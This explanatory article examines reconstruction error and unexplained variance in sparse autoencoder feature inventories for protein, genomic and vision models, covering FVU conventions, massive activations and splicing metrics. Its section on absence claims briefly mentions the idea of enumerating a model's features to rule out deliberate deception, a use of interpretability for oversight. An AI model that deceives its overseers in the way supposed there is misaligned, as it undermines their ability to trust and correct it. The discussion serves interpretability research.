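# Reconstruction error and unexplained variance in sparse autoencoder inventories of protein, genomic and vision models

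## What a sparse autoencoder inventory lists and what it leaves out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one. It learns a long list of patterns, called features, and rebuilds each internal state of the larger model as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then describe each feature in words, such as "zinc binding site" or "transmembrane helix", and read the list, or feature inventory, as a catalogue of what the larger model has learned. They developed the method mostly on language models and now also apply it to models of proteins, genomes, single cells and images.

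The sum never reconstructs an internal state exactly, and the inventory doesn't show what the missing part contains. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to say that a model has *not* learned something, though it hardly matters to someone browsing for interesting features.

### Activations and layers

These models pass their input through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has one vector of numbers, called the activation, for every position in the input. A position is one unit of the input, such as a token (a word or piece of a word) in text, a residue (one amino acid) in a protein, a nucleotide in DNA, a gene in a cell, or a patch in an image. Most SAEs work on the residual stream, which is the running sum of everything the layers have added.

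Inputs and outputs differ by field:

- Protein language models read a chain of amino acids and give the probability of each amino acid at each position. They learn from millions of protein sequences, as *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025) explains for ESM-2.
- Genomic models read DNA and predict the next nucleotide, so they can score a sequence or write a new one. The training data of Evo 2 ran to 9 trillion base pairs, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026).
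- Single-cell models read how strongly a cell expresses each gene. They fill in missing genes, or return a vector from which other software can guess the cell type.
- Vision transformers read an image as a grid of patches and return a class label or a vector that summarises the image.

### From activation to reconstruction and error

An activation has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each one is often hard to interpret on its own. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored in tiny artificial networks. Under this hypothesis, a model can store more concepts than it has dimensions if each concept has its own direction and the directions overlap slightly. Any single number then contributes to many concepts. An SAE is meant to recover the directions.

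It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ of $d$ numbers into a vector $\mathbf{z}$ of $m$ feature strengths, with $m$ much larger than $d$. The decoder turns $\mathbf{z}$ back into an approximate activation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. In the notation of Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, lightly shortened:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

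Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ scores the activation for one feature. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. The two $\mathbf{b}$ vectors are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of the scores to zero. In the classic version, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

The first term is the squared length of the mismatch. The second is the sum of the feature strengths times a constant $\lambda$, which works as a price on using features at all. Whatever the training achieves, every activation splits as

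$$\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{e}$$

where $\mathbf{e}$ is the reconstruction error. This is true by definition and looks trivial, but the inventory describes $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ while the model computes with $\mathbf{x}$.

Suppose a protein model represents each residue with four numbers, and its activation on one residue is (3, 4, 2, 1). The SAE has five features. For simplicity, the offsets are zero and the encoder scores each feature by taking the dot product of the activation and that feature's direction.

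| Feature | Direction | Score on (3, 4, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A, "inside a helix" | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 5 |
| B, "on the surface" | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| C, "near the start of the chain" | (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0) | 0 |
| D, "buried" | (0, 0, −1, 0) | −2 |
| E, no label | (−0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) | −0.2 |

Setting the negative scores to zero leaves A at 5 and B at 2. The decoder adds 5 × A = (3, 4, 0, 0) and 2 × B = (0, 0, 2, 0) to get (3, 4, 2, 0). The error is (0, 0, 0, 1). Its squared length is 1, compared with 30 for the whole activation, so the reconstruction looks good. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is a similar ratio computed over many activations. But no feature has a component along the fourth number. If the model uses that number to mark residues that bind zinc, the inventory has no entry for zinc binding even though the model has that information.

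### Ways of forcing sparsity

The toy case uses the ReLU function, which sets negative scores to zero and keeps the rest. ReLU alone doesn't guarantee few active features, so ReLU SAEs rely on the $\lambda$ penalty, which also pulls every strength towards zero. With $\lambda$ = 0.4, the toy loss is lowest when A's strength is 4.8 and B's is 1.8. The error becomes (0.12, 0.16, 0.2, 1), and some of it now concerns helices and surfaces, which the inventory lists.

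In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) drop the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest entries for each activation and trains on squared error alone. This avoids the shrinkage and lets the researcher set the number of active features directly, but $k$ is the same for every activation. With $k$ = 1, the toy SAE would keep A, drop B and leave an error of (0, 0, 2, 1), so "on the surface" would be part of the error for this residue even though the dictionary has an entry for it.

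In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced BatchTopK, which pools the allowance over a batch. Say $k$ = 2 and a second residue scores 6, 3 and 2.5 on its best features. The batch may keep four entries, and the four largest are 6, 5, 3 and 2.5, so the first residue gets one feature and the second gets three. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the pooling so that one protein's features don't depend on which other proteins are in the batch. One of their SAEs used a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. On the two language models they tried, BatchTopK also reconstructed activations better than TopK at the same average number of active features.

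That average, the expected number of non-zero entries in $\mathbf{z}$, is called L0. The total number of features, $m$, is the width. Terms vary between papers. Gao and colleagues call features "latents", and *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls the decoder directions "atoms". Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*, the documentation for SAEs on the ESMC family of protein models, calls the width "codebook size". Biohub's most heavily studied SAE has a width of 16,384 and allows 64 active features per residue. A protein of 300 residues therefore yields 300 sparse vectors, each with at most 64 non-zero entries.

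Researchers choose the width of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), so the model alone doesn't determine how many features an inventory lists. Biohub's *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* reports 16,384 features that organise protein biology "across every level of complexity", but Biohub also trained dictionaries of 8,192 and 131,072 features on the same layer. Width can also overstate how many features a dictionary uses, since some never activate. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 34 million features on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found that about 65% of them never activated over 10 million tokens.

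Increasing the width or L0 generally lowers the error, but low error doesn't prove that an inventory is good. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each activation its own entry, and nobody would learn anything from that list.

### Why list the features of a model with narrow outputs

When a researcher already has a concept in mind, a simple classifier on the raw activations usually detects it better than an SAE does, partly because the SAE's reconstruction carries less information than the activation it approximates. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept this and argue that the strength of SAEs is in finding concepts that nobody thought to specify.

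That is attractive for models that can't answer questions about what they know. A chatbot's answer to a question about DNA repair is a rough guide to what it has learned about the subject, but Geneformer, a single-cell model, returns gene predictions and vectors. Ihor Kendiukhov, a computer scientist at the University of Tübingen, argues that such outputs badly understate what biological models contain. Geneformer was trained on tens of millions of cells. Representing which pathway is active and what state the cell is in helps it predict a missing gene, but neither appears in the output. A benchmark that scores cell-type labels tests only a small part of this information.

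Evidence from inside the models partly supports this. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) built an inventory for every layer of Geneformer and a second model, scGPT. Between 29% and 59% of the features in a layer matched an entry in a biological database, meaning that the feature's top 20 genes overlapped with, for example, a known pathway more than chance would allow. Genes in a pathway also tend to rise and fall together, so a model could produce many of these matches by learning little more than co-expression. The argument also doesn't apply equally to every biological model. Kendiukhov thinks most of the value of protein structure models is in their outputs.

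### The absence claim

An absence claim is the conclusion that a model lacks a concept or capability because no feature for it turned up in the inventory. The ambition to make such claims predates the recent work on SAEs. *Toy Models of Superposition* proposed learning to enumerate all of a model's features as a way to gain confidence that it would never deliberately deceive. The complete list would give researchers a "universal quantifier", because they could go through every feature and say that each one is harmless.

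One well-tested feature is enough to show that a concept is in a model, however much else the SAE missed. Showing that a concept is absent requires both that no listed feature stands for it and that the inventory is complete, meaning that every concept in the model has a recognisable entry. The inventory can establish the first premise, but showing that it is complete requires other evidence.

Templeton and colleagues tested on a small scale whether a dictionary has a feature for every concept the model can use. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but their largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Someone who treated the inventory as complete would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked any knowledge of the rest. The missing boroughs may not all be in the reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues note that a model can represent something by combining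 broader features, as when "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. A concept can therefore lack its own feature even where the reconstruction is perfect.

The phrase "minimal regulatory logic" in the title of Kendiukhov's paper is also a claim of absence, though it rests on a more careful test than a search through labels. He took cells in which experimenters had turned down one transcription factor (a protein that switches other genes on or off) and tested whether the features that changed in Geneformer matched that factor's known targets. They did for 3 of 48 factors. Retraining the SAE on more varied tissue raised this to 5, and he concluded that the limit lay in Geneformer. Retraining changed the SAE's training data but not its size or sparsity, which limit how much it can represent, and Kendiukhov lists using only one setting for each as a limitation.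 A regulatory signal entirely in the reconstruction error would have given the same result.

### Three gaps in an inventory

**Activation that the SAE did not reconstruct** is commonly called dark matter. In the toy case, it is the zinc signal. The name comes from a July 2024 note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. An SAE with 13 million features had found features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, yet Claude could answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, which implied at least a hundred times more features, all of them rarer. He compared SAEs to a telescope that picks out the brightest stars first, and suggested that most features might be too rare ever to resolve. The scaling in Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries suggests that a concept occurring once in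 a billion tokens would get its own feature only in a dictionary with roughly a billion working features.

Olah used "dark matter" to mean rare features, and *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), on SAEs specialised for rare concepts, keeps that meaning. Engels and colleagues use the phrase for the variance in activations that an SAE leaves unexplained, which has the advantage of being measurable. The two senses overlap only partly, because a very rare feature adds almost nothing to the average variance, and some of the unexplained variance may not consist of features.

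**The SAE finds some features that nobody has labelled**, such as feature E in the toy table. These features are in the dictionary and contribute to the reconstruction, so no measure of error will reveal the missing labels, but better annotation could supply them without retraining. The number of unlabelled features can be large: Biohub released SAEs for every layer of three ESMC models but wrote feature descriptions for only one SAE. Unlabelled features can also be among the most important for a prediction. *PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) looked for features that predict the estimates made by Boltz-2, a protein structure model, of how tightly small molecules bind. Most of the ten most influential features at each layer studied were active on the small molecules, for which annotations hardly exist, so these features went unnamed.

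An SAE inventory leaves out features in any part of the model the SAE wasn't trained on. Templeton and colleagues studied only the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The interpretability company Goodfire and the Arc Institute trained their SAE on layer 26 of Evo 2 (*Interpreting Evo 2*). Even a perfect dictionary for layer 26 could miss a concept that the model forms and uses only in earlier layers. In Geneformer, Kendiukhov found that only 2–3% of the features at any layer had a close match in direction at the next. Some of the unmatched concepts are presumably still present in the next layer along a different direction, but a reader can't use one layer's list to tell which features another layer contains.

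An inventory can also miss part of a single layer. Boltz-2 keeps a vector for each position and another for every pair of positions, and an SAE trained only on the single-position vectors leaves out the pair vectors. Migliorini and colleagues built PairSAE to reconstruct both with one set of features.

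## Measuring the share of activation variance left unexplained

Reconstruction error is the one gap in an inventory that researchers routinely put a number on. The usual number is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which compares the SAE with the crudest possible reconstruction, one that returns the average activation whatever the input:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\text{mean of } \|\mathbf{e}\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}$$

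Here $\mathbf{e}$ is the reconstruction error, $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation, and both means run over all positions. The denominator is the variance of the activations, summed over their dimensions. FVU is 0 when reconstruction is perfect and 1 when the SAE does no better than always predicting $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$. A bad SAE can score above 1.

FVU is a ratio of squared lengths, so a small FVU can correspond to a fairly large error. At an FVU of 0.2, the error is typically about 45% as long as the activation's distance from the average, since √0.2 ≈ 0.45.

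Many papers instead report explained variance, which is 1 − FVU and is also called R². *Aligned Training* (2026) and *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) define it this way. "Normalised mean squared error" is often the same ratio as FVU, but some authors divide the error by the mean squared length of the activations, which compares the SAE with a reconstruction of all zeros.

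### How the conventions change the score

Suppose a protein model holds two numbers per residue, and its activations on four residues are (12, 1), (8, 1), (12, −1) and (8, −1). The average is (10, 0). An SAE reconstructs the first number exactly and always returns 0 for the second. Its squared errors add up to 4 and the squared distances from the average add up to 20, so the FVU is 0.2. The same reconstruction gets very different scores under other conventions:

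| Convention | Calculation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled over dimensions, compared with the mean | 1 − 4/20 | 80% |
| Pooled, compared with zero | 1 − 4/420 | 99.0% |
| R² for each dimension, then averaged | (1 + 0)/2 | 50% |
| Pooled, compared with the mean, start token included | 1 − 4/8,020 | 99.95% |

Comparing with zero inflates the score whenever the average activation is far from zero. In the toy case, the average activation accounts for 400 of the 420. An SAE can store that average in its offset without learning anything about individual residues.

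Averaging R² over dimensions gives each dimension the same weight, however little it varies. This makes it easier to notice that the SAE doesn't reconstruct the second number at all, but the result depends on the choice of axes. If the model stored the same information on axes rotated by 45 degrees, the averaged score would be 80%, while the pooled score would stay the same.

The last row adds a token that marks the start of the chain. Its activation is (110, 0), and the SAE reconstructs it exactly. This token moves the average activation to (30, 0) and raises the sum of squared distances from the average to 8,020, but the SAE's errors on the four residues are unchanged.

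Some scores also leave out part of the error. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error instead of its mean square, so an error that is the same on every input doesn't affect the score. If the toy SAE always returned 3 for the second number, its FVU on the four residues would be 2, but this score would still be 80%. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) builds its score from squared correlations, which are unaffected both by a constant error and by a reconstruction that is too small by a constant factor.

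Cosine similarity, the other common score, measures only whether the reconstruction points the same way as the activation. For a single activation,

$$\frac{\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{x}\|^2} \;\ge\; 1-\cos^2(\mathbf{x},\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

with equality when the reconstruction has the best possible length for its direction. A cosine of 0.9 therefore means that at least 19% of the squared length is missing. It can be much more, because a reconstruction in exactly the right direction but half as long as it should be has a cosine of 1 and misses 25%. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) handles this by also reporting the factor by which the reconstructions would have to be rescaled to minimise the squared error. Cosine similarity also takes zero as its reference point unless someone subtracts the mean first, so the toy SAE averages 0.994 on the four residues.

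The choice of metric can change which SAE looks best. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) compared SAEs for versions of the vision model DINOv2. The SAE with the highest explained variance (0.81) did not have the highest cosine similarity.

### Massive activations

Real models also have tokens like the start token in the toy case. Many transformers produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few fixed dimensions at a few positions. In the language model LLaMA2-7B, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found them in two dimensions, at the first token and often at a full stop or line break. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30–40 at most in some other models. In the affected models, one or two directions accounted for 50–90% of the variance in the middle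 layers.

These values vary enormously between positions but carry little information about most inputs. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that they give the affected tokens a nearly constant activation that persists across layers and works like a built-in parameter of the model. The same tokens often serve as attention sinks, which receive a lot of attention from other positions regardless of their meaning. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the large values appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. They are also hard to remove by changing a language model's architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models a separate, protected channel for their answer, and training recreated the outliers inside it.

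Training and FVU both use squared error, so an SAE gets most of its score from reconstructing this direction, which is easy to do. The score can therefore be excellent even when the SAE misses much of what distinguishes one input from another.

### Splitting the variance

The first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which activations vary most. Call its unit vector $\mathbf{v}_1$ and the share of the variance along it $w_1$. Any error splits into a part along $\mathbf{v}_1$ and a part at right angles to it, and by Pythagoras their squared lengths add up:

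$$\|\mathbf{e}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{e}_{\text{PC1}}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{e}_{\text{content}}\|^2$$

The variance splits in the same way. If the total is $V$, then $w_1V$ lies along PC1 and $(1-w_1)V$ lies outside it. Each part has its own FVU, which is the mean squared error in that part divided by the variance in that part. The mean squared errors are therefore $w_1V\cdot\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}$ and $(1-w_1)V\cdot\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$. Adding them and dividing by $V$ gives

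$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

If the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, the first term vanishes and

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}$$

In the toy case with the start token, PC1 is the first number, $w_1$ is 8,016/8,020 and total FVU is 4/8,020. Content FVU is exactly 1, so outside PC1 the SAE does no better than predicting the average. Removing the start token raises total FVU from 0.0005 to 0.2 but leaves content FVU at 1.

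### Measurements on language models

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how far this goes in practice. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features on the middle layers of ten language models, using 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text for each model and a width of four times the activation's dimension. They then scored the SAEs for nine of the models on 200,000 tokens of held-out text. Six of the nine were:

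| Model | Variance on PC1 | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.0004 | 0.330 |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 0.0044 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.74% | 0.0083 | 0.255 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.50% | 0.0128 | 0.284 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.58% | 0.0467 | 0.208 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.29% | 0.0667 | 0.217 |

The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33% of the variance outside PC1, so their total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is about 890 times lower than their content FVU, which excludes PC1. The models' ranking also changes completely between the two measures. Qwen's total FVU is 180 times lower than Gemma-2-9B's, but its content FVU is the highest of all nine models. Error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error, so the shortcut formula matched the measured ratios to within 0.2%.

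An explained variance near 1 means that the reconstruction keeps nearly all the information in the original only if information is spread in proportion to variance, and massive activations are a clear exception. These results undermine the common practice, followed in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, of inferring from a score near 1 that little information was lost.

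The SAEs did learn something outside PC1. Delisle and Tan compared them with principal component analysis (PCA) restricted to the best 64 components for each token. On the same Qwen activations, PCA left 47% of the content variance unexplained, while an SAE left 32%.

The name "content FVU" is slightly inaccurate, because the measure excludes PC1, which sometimes carries content too. When Delisle and Tan replaced each activation's PC1 value with the average for its position in the text, GPT-2's prediction loss rose only from 3.929 to 3.933, so PC1 carried almost nothing beyond position. In Qwen-2.5-7B the loss rose from 2.58 to 4.44, which suggests that PC1 carried other information as well. Where no direction dominates, PC1 could be an ordinary signal, such as whether a residue is buried, and content FVU would leave it out. Content FVU therefore supplements total FVU but can't replace it.

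Leaving out special tokens sometimes removes the problem. When Delisle and Tan excluded the first position, PC1's share of the variance fell from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. But it stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B and fell only from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B, so anyone who drops the start token still needs to measure $w_1$.

The share of variance held by the first principal component (PC1) needs to be measured at each layer. In Pythia-160M, PC1 held 21% of the variance after layer 1, 93% after layer 3 and 45% after layer 10. A plot of total FVU against depth would therefore partly reflect the rise and fall of massive activations, even if the SAEs were equally good at every layer.

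### Released dictionaries

Delisle and Tan also scored SAEs published by other groups. The ratio of content FVU to total FVU was typically 1.02 to 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. It was typically 1.49 for a Pythia-160M dictionary, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen Scope.

The Qwen Scope figure mostly reflects a mismatch between training and testing. Its developers removed activations of extreme length before training, so the SAEs never learned to reconstruct them. At layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, one dictionary had a total FVU of 0.23 on all tokens but a content FVU of 20.8, meaning that its squared error outside PC1 was about 21 times the variance there. Dropping the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths lowered content FVU to 0.34. It also raised total FVU to 0.33, because the dropped activations accounted for most of the variance, so a researcher looking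 only at total FVU would have concluded that the dictionary was worse on ordinary text than on all text.

The length of the input can also change the score. For the released Pythia-160M dictionary, total FVU was 0.024 on passages of 128 tokens and 0.119 on passages of 2,049 tokens, while content FVU only fell from 0.194 to 0.178. First positions make up a smaller share of the tokens in longer passages, so PC1's share of the variance falls from 88% to 33%.

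### Removing PC1 before training

Delisle and Tan's repair, which they call bypass, is to take PC1 out of the SAE's job altogether:

1. Find PC1 from the training activations, after subtracting their mean.
2. Subtract each activation's component along PC1 and train the SAE on what remains.
3. Add the exact PC1 component and the mean back to the SAE's output whenever the model needs a full activation.

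In Qwen-2.5-7B this cut content FVU by 34%, from 0.330 to 0.218. The model's performance also degraded 44% less when it ran on the reconstructions. In the other eight models content FVU fell by only 0.8–4.9%, although in most of them the highest-ranked features became much more consistent between training runs.

The gain probably comes from freeing features to represent parts of the activation other than PC1. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the standard SAE's 64 active features pointed at least slightly along PC1 in the three models that Delisle and Tan checked, leaving almost none for the rest of the activation. On ordinary tokens, about 3 features did so in GPT-2 but 27 in Qwen-2.5-7B, which may be why Qwen benefited much more. Bypass also carries one extra number per token, the PC1 component, but this isn't the main source of the gain. With only 63 features plus that number,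 Qwen kept 99% of the improvement, and three other models kept 68–80%.

Bypass mostly makes the measurement less misleading. It still leaves 11–28% of the content variance unexplained across the nine models, so massive activations distort the score but account for only a small part of the missing content.

Total FVU can favour the wrong SAE. In Delisle and Tan's comparison on Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction has about the same variance, cut content FVU from 0.323 to 0.196. But it raised total FVU from 0.0004 to 0.001, because the SAE became slightly worse at reconstructing PC1. Total and content FVU rank SAEs trained on the same activations in the same order only when all of them reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly.

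### DINOv2-base

Vision transformers have a similar problem, but the outliers are among the image patches themselves. Leaving out the special tokens therefore doesn't help. Delisle and Tan trained BatchTopK SAEs with 6,144 features and an average of 32 active ones on patch activations from layer 8 of DINOv2-base, a vision transformer that learned from unlabelled images. The longest activation was 57 times the median length, and PC1 held 96.2% of the variance. Total FVU was 0.013, so

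$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{0.013}{1-0.962} = \frac{0.013}{0.038} \approx 0.34$$

The measured content FVU, the fraction of variance outside one direction that the SAE leaves unexplained, was 0.343. The SAE therefore misses about a third of this variance, although it appears to miss about 1% of the model's information about each patch. Bypass helped little, lowering content FVU to 0.333.

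Registers have a much larger effect on total FVU. These are extra tokens where the model can store intermediate results instead of reusing background patches. In a version of DINOv2-base trained with registers, PC1 held only 4% of the patch variance. Total FVU was 0.428, 33 times that of the SAE for the original model, while content FVU was 0.441, less than a third higher. Adding a register to the original model without retraining it, and redirecting the output of 50 neurons to that register, gave nearly the same result (total FVU 0.415, content FVU 0.429). Redirecting only two neurons left 76% of the variance on PC1 and a total FVU of 0.085. The total FVU of a vision SAE therefore depends heavily on whether the model has registers, so a difference in total FVU between two vision models doesn't necessarily mean that one SAE is worse.

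Normalisation also narrows the gap between total and content FVU. If researchers scale every activation to the same length before encoding and scoring it, a massive activation counts no more than any other. Delisle and Tan tested this on one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. Content FVU was 10.9 times total FVU on the original activations and 1.03 times on the normalised ones. But the normalised score doesn't measure errors in an activation's length, and normalising before training doesn't reliably produce a better SAE. In Qwen-2.5-7B, one form of normalisation raised content FVU from 0.32 to 0.47, measured after converting the reconstructions back to the original scale.

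### What to report

Delisle and Tan tested language and vision models only. Whether a published figure for a protein or genomic model has the same flaw depends on $w_1$ at the layer in question, which anyone with access to the activations can compute in minutes. A reader can interpret an FVU if its authors give:

- the baseline (the mean or zero), whether they pooled or averaged over dimensions, and whether they normalised the activations
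- the tokens they included, especially start, end and register tokens, and the length of the inputs
- the held-out data they used, which for proteins should ideally exclude close relatives of the training sequences
- L0 and width
- total FVU, content FVU and $w_1$
- the spread over inputs as well as the mean.

L0 and width can have a large effect on FVU. In one set of GPT-2 SAEs, Delisle and Tan lowered content FVU from 0.149 to 0.131 by doubling the width and to 0.113 by doubling the number of active features. Comparing an SAE with a deliberately poor one also helps. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze the decoder of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B at random directions and trained the rest. This SAE still explained 43% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained one, so a score of about 40% is not evidence that the dictionary's directions are meaningful.

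The spread of FVU across inputs matters most for claims that a feature is absent. If every protein contributes equally to the variance, a mean FVU of 0.1 could come from an SAE that misses a tenth of the variance on each protein, or from one that reconstructs 90% of proteins perfectly and returns the average activation for the rest. In the second case, the inventory might contain nothing specific to the remaining 10% of proteins. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of each score alongside the mean.

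FVU can also be computed for a single input by dividing its squared reconstruction error by the squared distance between its activation and the average activation. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) do this for images in CLIP, a model that matches images to text. They use SAE features to adjust CLIP's image vectors before classification, but when an image's FVU is too high, they discard the adjustment and use CLIP's original output. Someone who can't find a concept in an inventory could similarly check FVU on inputs where the concept should appear. If FVU is high on known zinc-binding proteins, the lack of a zinc feature is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent zinc binding.

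## Measuring the performance lost when reconstructions replace activations

FVU treats errors of the same length equally, whatever their direction. But a model's later layers depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others, so a small error can ruin a prediction while a larger one leaves it unchanged. Researchers measure this effect directly by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and checking how much worse its predictions become.

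### Splicing

Researchers call this substitution splicing. They usually score it by cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$ over positions, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The unit is the nat. A model that guesses uniformly among the 20 amino acids has a loss of ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats, and one that is always certain of the right answer has a loss of 0. The protocol in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes three runs over the same held-out sequences:

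1. Run the intact model and record its loss, $\text{CE}_{\text{intact}}$.
2. Run the model again, but at the SAE's layer replace the activation $\mathbf{x}$ at every position with its reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Let the later layers continue from there and record $\text{CE}_{\text{spliced}}$.
3. Run it a third time with a vector of zeros in place of every activation, and record $\text{CE}_{\text{ablated}}$.

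Two scores follow. Added loss is the rise in loss caused by the splice, and loss recovered is the share of the gap between the ablated and the intact model that the reconstruction closes:

$$\Delta\text{CE} = \text{CE}_{\text{spliced}} - \text{CE}_{\text{intact}}, \qquad \text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\Delta\text{CE}}{\text{CE}_{\text{ablated}} - \text{CE}_{\text{intact}}}$$

*ProtSAE* (2025) and *InterPLM* (2024) apply the same formula to protein models, also with zeros as the ablation. Small choices can change the result, such as how to treat padding, the filler that brings short sequences in a batch up to a common length. Papers that publish a score should state whether padding positions count towards the loss and whether the splice applies to them.

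### How the ablation baseline sets the score

Loss recovered depends on the ablated model as well as on the SAE. Suppose a protein model has a loss of 2 nats and zeroing its activations raises the loss to 5, a gap of 3 nats. An SAE that recovers 98.4% of the gap, the lowest score for any layer in *InterPLM*, adds 0.016 × 3 = 0.048 nats per position. The model then gives the correct residue about 5% less probability at a typical position. If the gap were 10 nats, the same percentage would mean an added loss of 0.16 nats.

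The zeroed model in this example does much worse than guessing. When every position holds the same vector, the later layers have no information about the input. The best they could do is to predict each amino acid at its overall frequency, for a loss of about 2.9 nats. The other 2.1 nats arise because a vector of zeros is unlike anything these layers processed in training. Mean ablation, which writes in the average activation instead, removes just as much information but should cause less of this extra damage. Say it leaves the toy model with a loss of 3.1:

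| Baseline | Loss | Gap | SAE that adds 0.048 nats | SAE that always returns the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 5.0 | 3.0 | 98.4% | 63% |
| Mean ablation | 3.1 | 1.1 | 95.6% | 0% |
| Guessing from amino acid frequencies | 2.9 | 0.9 | 94.7% | −22% |

Under zero ablation, an SAE with no active features would score 63% just because its offset stores the average activation. Gao and colleagues also object that zeroing the residual stream causes such a high loss that even a very poor reconstruction can get a high score. Zero ablation is still common despite this problem.

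Massive activations can shift the mean used in mean ablation, so the result depends on which tokens the mean includes. It's simplest to publish the intact loss and the added loss in nats, because readers can then apply any baseline they like.

### Masked models and visible residues

Masked models, such as those in the ESM family, often have the correct token in their input, unlike models that predict the next token. *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (2024) describes the standard training procedure, which selects 15% of the residues, replaces 80% of those with a mask token and 10% with a random amino acid, leaves the remaining 10% unchanged, and calculates the loss only at the selected positions. If someone instead feeds in a complete protein and scores every residue, the model can do well mostly by copying. An SAE's reconstructions can then score well even if they preserve only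 which amino acid is at each position.

An idealised example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the model could give every correct residue a probability of 30% from context alone. Its loss on a masked residue is then −ln 0.3 = 1.204. On a visible residue it should be more confident but not certain, because half of the visible residues that counted towards the training loss were random substitutes. By Bayes' rule, the best probability to give the visible residue is 90%, for a loss of 0.105 when that residue is correct.

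If we splice in, at the last layer, an SAE with one feature for each amino acid and one for the mask token, we lose everything the model had computed from context. The best prediction for a visible residue falls to 52.5%, and for a masked residue to a uniform guess of 5%.

| Positions scored | Intact loss | Spliced loss | Ablated loss (uniform guess) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.105 | 0.644 | 2.996 | 81% |
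| Masked | 1.204 | 2.996 | 2.996 | 0% |

This SAE's inventory has no features for structure or function, yet it recovers 81% of the loss on visible residues. Adding a few features for the most common contexts would bring it closer to 100%.

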